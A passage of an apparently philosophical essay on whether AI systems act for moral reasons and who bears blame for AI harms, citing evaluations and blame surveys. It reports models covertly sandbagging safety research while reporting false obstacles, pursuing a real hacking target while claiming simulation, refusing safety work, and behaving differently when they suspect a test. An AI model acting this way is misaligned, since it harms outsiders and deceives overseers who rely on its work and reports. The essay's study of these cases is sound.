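| Mythos 5 | A line stating that a system was live on the public internet | It never continued by the same route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one |
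| Opus 4.7 | A record showing the target company was years old | Almost none: it approached the target in 67% of runs instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It approached the target in 23% of runs, mostly just to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | It stopped in every run |

In the first row, the signs raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet the model carried on as often as before. Opus 4.7 already took the company to be real but assumed that it had agreed to take part, so further proof that it was real unsurprisingly made no difference. A human security tester may also attack a real company that has hired her. Consent is a moral reason, and Opus 4.7 responded to signs that it was missing. Its fault was that it hardly ever asked about consent, questioning its authorisation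 in only 1.5% of reruns. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

An unreleased research model stopped of its own accord when it recognised a real company's name. But when researchers reran it from that point, it stopped only 5.5% of the time, and never when they replaced the name with a fictitious one. It appears to have responded to the right reason, but very weakly. It also quit every time when it had lost its original target and the instructions let it quit without penalty.

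Some of this behavior may have less to do with moral reasons than with a tendency to continue whatever the model's recent text has been doing. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task immediately before its next action, it stopped 90% of the time, compared with only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The model's claims about simulation may be a result of this tendency to continue, rather than the cause of its behavior. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal states found weak hints of unstated doubts, but these are too uncertain to settle whether the model was fooling itself.

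Mythos 5's behavior can fairly be called reckless, but it is harder to say whether the model could be to blame for it. The model stopped when harm to outsiders was certain, so it has some capacity to respond to that harm as a reason. However, an agent that gives almost no weight to probable harm and decisive weight to certain harm doesn't show the understandable pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require. Human recklessness has a similar pattern, but people blame a reckless driver because they think he could have taken the risk seriously, and the experiments don't establish that Mythos 5 could have done so.

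### Doing worse work because of an ethical doubt

The models discussed so far failed to act on a reason they could recognise. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes what may be the opposite, which OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra. Staff using the model for AI safety research had noticed it abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist.

OpenAI's researchers built pairs of coding tasks in which the code was technically the same, but the names, comments and documentation presented one task as safety research and the other as research on making AI more capable. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the fullest figures in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. GPT-6 Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. Excluding the runs in which it openly refused narrowed the gap only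 to 5 points, but excluding every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt narrowed it to 0.75 points.

In one real case, researchers were training a model to evade monitoring. Astra reasoned that repairing some code might help the experiment, so it withheld the repair and didn't tell them. This looks more like acting on a moral reason than anything Mythos 5 did, because Astra identified a possible harm and treated it as a reason not to help. It may have misjudged the harm, since the research was meant to make AI safer, but people also act for moral reasons on mistaken beliefs, as when a father tries to protect his son by refusing a safe vaccine he thinks is dangerous.

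But the figures don't prove that the doubts caused the poor work. Runs that contained doubts may have differed in other ways. Astra may also have reacted to alarming words rather than to what the research would do. With instructions to be careful, the gap grew by half, which suggests general overcaution. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, thinks the simplest explanation is that the model finds such tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*).

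The concealment matters morally whatever the motive. An engineer who thinks a project is wrong can say so and decline, and her manager can then answer her doubts or give the work to someone else. If she instead hands in poor work and blames the equipment, she deceives colleagues who rely on her and avoids having to justify her refusal. So even if Astra acted on one moral reason, it ignored another. Concealment can sometimes be justified because openness would defeat the purpose, as when a clerk pretends to lose the papers of a family facing persecution. Nothing suggests that Astra was in that position, and OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research. In most of the sessions that first worried staff, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform.

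Training may even have taught Astra to hide its reluctance. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points while the model trained on scored tasks, and one scoring program scored covert underperformance higher than either open refusal or full help. OpenAI could not establish that this was the cause. Other models have refused openly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that two Claude models frequently declined to engage with safety research, and it confirmed no sabotage in any of the four models tested. An open refusal may be just as mistaken as covert underperformance, but others can question it.

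### When several agents share a task

People tend to do less about a problem when others could deal with it, which psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility". Teams of language-model agents could do the same. If Dana's office had given one assistant the calendar, another the reservation system and a third the messages to clients, each might notice the missing booking and leave it to the others. Dana's loss would be the same as if a single assistant had let her down, so the moral reason to act would be the same. The office could give one assistant role responsibility for catching such problems. But if the assistants acted on a danger only once it was their job, their conduct would depend more on the role than on the danger. People behave this way too, and we don't usually conclude that they never act for moral reasons. However, a person who walks past an accident because others are watching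 can often see afterwards that she should have stopped. If an assistant did better once it was in charge, that wouldn't show whether it could see that it should have acted before, because it might simply be following the instruction to take charge.

### How far moral training carries over

A model that has learned a reason, and not just a set of approved answers, should apply it in situations that look different from its training. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. After they trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

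One would expect this result if explanations taught the model something about why an act is wrong, while drilling taught it only what to do in certain cases. The model might instead have learned to play a decent character, and so to behave as that character would. These two accounts are hard to tell apart, and both may be true, since part of having a decent character is noticing the right reasons.

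The philosopher Raphaël Millière is less hopeful, arguing in *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment* (2025) that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, instils shallow dispositions rather than an ability to deliberate about norms. His evidence is that users can get models to misbehave by setting one norm against another, such as helpfulness against avoiding harm. A thoughtful person can notice the conflict and work out which norm should take priority. Mythos 5 fits his description in one respect, since pressure to finish a task overrode a concern that it could state when asked.

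Newer models did better in Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking exercise. Claude Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Adding more kinds of alignment training also reduced biased reasoning in situations that the training had not covered. But whenever the two newer models did something severely harmful, they had first said, correctly, that their surroundings were fake.

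That makes the improvement difficult to interpret. A model may do less harm in tests because it gives more weight to the people it could hurt, or because it has become better at recognising when it is being tested. An earlier study, carried out in 2025 by OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, had the same problem. It examined "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. After OpenAI's o3 model was trained against one type of covert action, its rate of covert actions across 26 varied tests fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, but its output also mentioned more often that it might be under evaluation.

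Present agents can recognise many moral reasons and sometimes change their conduct in response, as Opus 4.7 did when it learned that it lacked permission. They respond more reliably to a clear instruction than to the facts that would justify one. To find out whether a model would spare a stranger for the stranger's sake, researchers would need a situation in which the model had no reason to suspect a test and no instruction to obey. Simulations are still a poor substitute for such a situation, and it would be wrong to put a real stranger at risk.

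## Does blaming machines excuse the people behind them?

If Dana blames the assistant for the missing room, she may stop asking whether the vendor tested it properly and why her office relied on it. Some philosophers regard this as the main danger of calling machines responsible. Others worry more that if machines can't be responsible, there may be nobody to blame when something goes wrong, because people have less and less control over what machines do.

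### How a responsibility gap could arise

The fear of having nobody to blame goes back at least to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. With ordinary machines, control passes to the buyer along with the instructions. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the buyer had no reason to expect that.

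Machines that learn upset this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. In another, a rover on Mars learns from video images which ground is easy to cross, and later drives into a hole. Everyone involved seems to have an excuse:

- The user gave no command that caused the harm. The rover's own software chose the route.
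- The programmer wrote a sound learning method but could not predict what the machine would do once it had learned from experience. The rover gained that experience only after it landed.
- The machine is not a moral agent, or so most people in this debate assume.

Matthias doesn't think better engineering would solve the problem. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by looking inside it. Having a person check every decision may defeat the purpose of using the machine. For example, he describes a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsies and is meant for places with no experienced pathologist to check its results.

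Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion about the autonomous aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. He holds that if an agent acts from its own ends, nobody else can be responsible for what it does, including the people who programmed it. He objects to an army simply insisting that the commanding officer is responsible, because officers would then sometimes be held entirely responsible for actions they had no control over (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*).

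Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He argues that respect for an enemy requires that someone can answer for the decision to kill him, and that the enemy's family is entitled to know who that is and why he was killed. Sparrow thinks requiring a human to approve each attack would help only for a while, because battles are becoming too fast for human operators.

The argument is weak where it claims that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. Suppose a nightclub owner hires a bouncer he knows to be violent, and the bouncer beats up a customer. The bouncer acted for his own ends, yet people would blame the owner too. Sparrow's officer has a better excuse if he had no reason to expect an atrocity, but that excuse depends on what he knew, not on whether the aircraft made its own decision.

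### What people still answer for

Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warning of the dangers. This concession matters because someone who can't predict a particular mistake may still know that mistakes of that kind will happen. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues on these grounds that users are responsible for what an AI system causes if they knowingly ran the risk (reported in Stuart and Kneer 2021, *Guilty Artificial Minds*).

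Some philosophers would decide in advance who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already offers a way to work out who is responsible.

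A blank check would give the dead soldiers' families someone to question. A general who had signed one might also think harder before sending the aircraft. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person blameworthy. A mother who offers to take the blame for her son's burglary doesn't become guilty of it. The general would be answerable for the bombing, and perhaps liable, but whether she deserved resentment would still depend on what she knew and did.

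Matthias's argument also assumes that control leaves the maker's hands, which is often untrue of chatbots. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, argue that AI companies are morally responsible when the use of their chatbots leads to harm, even if they can't perfectly control the output. The companies keep some control after release, and they can monitor how people use the product. A candle maker can do neither. (A company that publishes a model for anyone to download gives up much of this control, though it still chose to publish.)

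In the remaining cases, everyone took proper care and a machine did harm anyway. Some of these are just accidents. Matthias says that if a remote-controlled rover is lost in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. A learning rover that drives into a hole seems no different. A gap appears only when the machine seems to have done something *wrong*, as the aircraft did, but lacks what it would need to be blameworthy. Sparrow expects even very intelligent machines to fall into this grey area. If he is wrong and some future aircraft is a full moral agent, the aircraft is to blame and there is no gap.

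### The wish to punish someone

People may want to blame someone even when nobody deserves blame, a mismatch Danaher (2016) called a "retribution gap." As *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2023) sets out his argument, people want to find and punish a culprit whenever an agent causes serious harm, but autonomous machines will sometimes do harm for which nobody is responsible.

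Danaher foresees several bad results. People may blame a programmer who took every precaution, or blame the robot and overlook a programmer who took none. Manufacturers could encourage them to blame the robot. If courts keep refusing to punish anyone, people may lose trust in the law. Danaher, who favours retribution, also fears that its opponents will use such cases to argue for abandoning it.

Not everyone will see that last result as a drawback. Someone who agrees with Cogley that the wish to see wrongdoers suffer is morally suspect may welcome a reason to outgrow it. Kneer and Christen add that the psychological evidence is mixed on whether people are retributivists by nature.

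### What people say when asked

Many philosophers have assumed that ordinary people would find it absurd to blame a machine. Stuart and Kneer tested this by asking 513 people in the United States about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was either a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and knew about the pollution in only half the versions. Either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain prevented any harm. Each participant read one version and answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

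Jarvis's knowledge affected the answers far more than what kind of agent Jarvis was. The table shows the strength of each factor's effect on a standard scale, where 0 means no effect and anything below 0.06 is small.

| Question | Effect of human, company or robot | Effect of knowing about the pollution |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 0.001 | 0.189 |
| How much blame does Jarvis deserve? | 0.038 | 0.219 |
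| Did Jarvis know? | 0.009 | 0.574 |
| Did Jarvis want to pollute? | 0.006 | 0.132 |

Only blame differed significantly between the three kinds of agent. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human, and generally blamed the robot somewhat less. When they could choose to say that an agent merely "had information" about the pollution, they were no more likely to say it of the robot than of the human.

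The robot that knew about the pollution also received *less* blame when people fell ill than when the rain saved them. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once someone has been hurt, people keep looking for a human to hold responsible. If that is right, people may resist excusing humans when it matters most, after someone has been harmed. Nobody tested this explanation directly.

Kneer and Christen put a version of Sparrow's case to 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In it, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot, either a human or an AI system, bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Participants thought the bombing equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI pilot much less responsible than the human one, by about 0.9 standard deviations, but the AI's average responsibility rating was above the middle of the scale.

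In Kneer and Christen's study, participants held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human pilot, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Kneer and Christen conclude that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems, but this holds only in the sense that the general who sent the AI received less blame than a human pilot would have received for the same bombing. So some of the responsibility seems to have moved up to the general and some to have stayed with the machine.

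### The user, the AI and the developer

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) examined how people divide responsibility. In the basic story, a man called Henry asks an AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to hack into bank accounts. The researchers varied who made each decision, and British and American participants rated each party from 0 to 100.

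| Story | Henry as cause | Henry's blame | AI as cause | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 87 | 62 | 47 |
| Henry asks for money; the AI decides to hack | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 48 | 49 | 78 | 73 |
| The AI tells Henry to hack the bank | 84 | 87 | 56 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money; Henry decides to hack | 93 | 94 | 27 | 26 |

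Participants mostly blamed whoever decided to break the law. When a human or an AI gave the criminal order and the other carried it out, participants put more blame on the human in either role. Carro and Lagnado think people see an AI that obeys an order as having little freedom to refuse, whereas a human could have said no.

In a further study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the scenario. When Henry ordered the hacking and the developer had released the system despite worrying test results, Henry received an average blame rating of 88, the developer 78 and the AI 49. When Henry asked only for money and the developer had skipped proper safety tests, participants judged that the developer had caused the outcome about as much as the AI had. The developer's presence hardly changed how participants judged the AI, but it led them to judge Henry more leniently than participants in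 the earlier study had, even though in this version he had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised.

Carro and Lagnado see these results as evidence against the responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible. But in both stories the developer had been careless or worse. Matthias and Sparrow are concerned with harm that happens after everyone has taken reasonable care, and the study contains no such case.

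Another result better supports the fear that machines will serve as scapegoats. Carro and Lagnado retold the story in which Henry asks only for money, but described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Henry's blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing in both versions.

Other research finds that people treat machines as responsible up to a point. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) used real bail cases from Florida to ask people about human and AI advisers and decision-makers. Participants blamed humans and AI about equally and expected both to justify their decisions, but were more inclined to give humans the duty of protecting the defendant's rights and preventing further crimes. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï,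 2026) covers 36 studies and concludes that people attribute an "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency to machines. The degree varies with the machine's appearance and behaviour, the observer's age and culture, and the setting. Few of the studies measured perceived moral agency directly, so the review relies partly on indirect signs such as blame.

### Why a survey can't show who is responsible

None of these studies shows that a machine was to blame. Participants read stories stating, for instance, that the robot knew about the pollution, but philosophers disagree about whether a real robot could know such a thing in the sense that matters for blame. Stuart and Kneer acknowledge that people who attribute mental states to machines may be mistaken.

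Henry's responsibility depends on what he asked for, what he could have foreseen and whether he should have monitored the AI, not on how people rate his blame. If people's ratings settled who was responsible, a software company could make its customers less blameworthy by describing its product as two programs instead of one.

Stuart and Kneer still think such attitudes matter, because if blaming machines becomes common, it will eventually gain moral and legal significance. Jurors and voters bring their attitudes to their decisions, and Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causes often rest on common sense. The studies are therefore useful for predicting when people will overlook a developer's carelessness, though not for establishing that a developer was careless.

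### Sharing blame without reducing it

People who oppose calling machines responsible usually have such oversights in mind. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) traces the delegation of moral authority to artificial agents back to myths such as the Golem. It argues that the ethical risk comes from displacing human responsibility, not from machine autonomy. Others object that holding a machine responsible is meaningless because the machine can't understand what it did or how people react.

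On the other side, Lima and colleagues discuss holding AI systems responsible *alongside* people. Some philosophers already treat humans and machines that work together as a single extended agent whose parts all share the responsibility. The main argument for this position is that blame does not come in a fixed amount. If two men steal a piano together, each is fully to blame for the theft.

This seems correct about what people deserve, but it is less secure as a prediction of how people will judge. Participants judged Henry less harshly when the story had more parties in it, even though they rated each party on a separate scale. So even if a machine is to blame, its makers may mislead people by saying so without mentioning their own decisions.

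Suppose the vendor had tested the assistant thoroughly and had good reason to trust it. The vendor would then be less to blame for Dana's loss, but its excuse would come from the care it took, and would be just as good whether the assistant was blameworthy or a mere tool. A pharmacist who relies on well-tested scales has the same excuse when the scales fail, and nobody thinks that scales are moral agents.

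### Who pays and whom the law pursues

Compensation, unlike blame, comes in a fixed amount. If one party pays for a victim's entire loss, the others owe the victim nothing more. Making a machine legally liable could therefore save its owner money, and if the machine had no money, the victim would get nothing.

List, who compares AI systems with companies, proposes backing an AI system's liability with assets or insurance. Victims could then collect compensation without proving which programmer was at fault. Insurers might also charge more for systems with bad records, which would give developers a reason to make their systems safer.

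Making a machine legally liable could protect victims or owners, depending on whether its liability adds to the owner's or replaces it. Suppose a self-driving taxi is liable in its own right, carries $100,000 of insurance, and causes injuries that cost $400,000. If the taxi's liability replaces the owner's, the victim loses $300,000. If it adds to the owner's, the victim can recover the rest from the owner. Company law raises a similar problem when a firm puts a risky business into a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Insurance also doesn't settle who is morally responsible, since it can pay for an accident that was nobody's fault. Nor does a payout give a bereaved family an explanation of why the accident happened.

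For now, people who go to court over harm by AI systems sue a human or a company. Carro and Lagnado mention the families of two American teenagers who died by suicide after becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. The families blame the chatbots, but they are suing the companies that made them. To win such a case, a plaintiff normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without something the defendant did. That is often difficult because many people and programs contribute to what an AI system does.

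California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from shifting blame to it by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it.

Foreseeability is also central to the suit that California brought against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If so, the break-in falls outside the gap that Matthias described, in which programmers had taken proper care and could not have predicted the harm. The state doesn't need to show that the agents were mere tools, because OpenAI would have to answer for the safeguards even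 if the agents were reckless in their own right.
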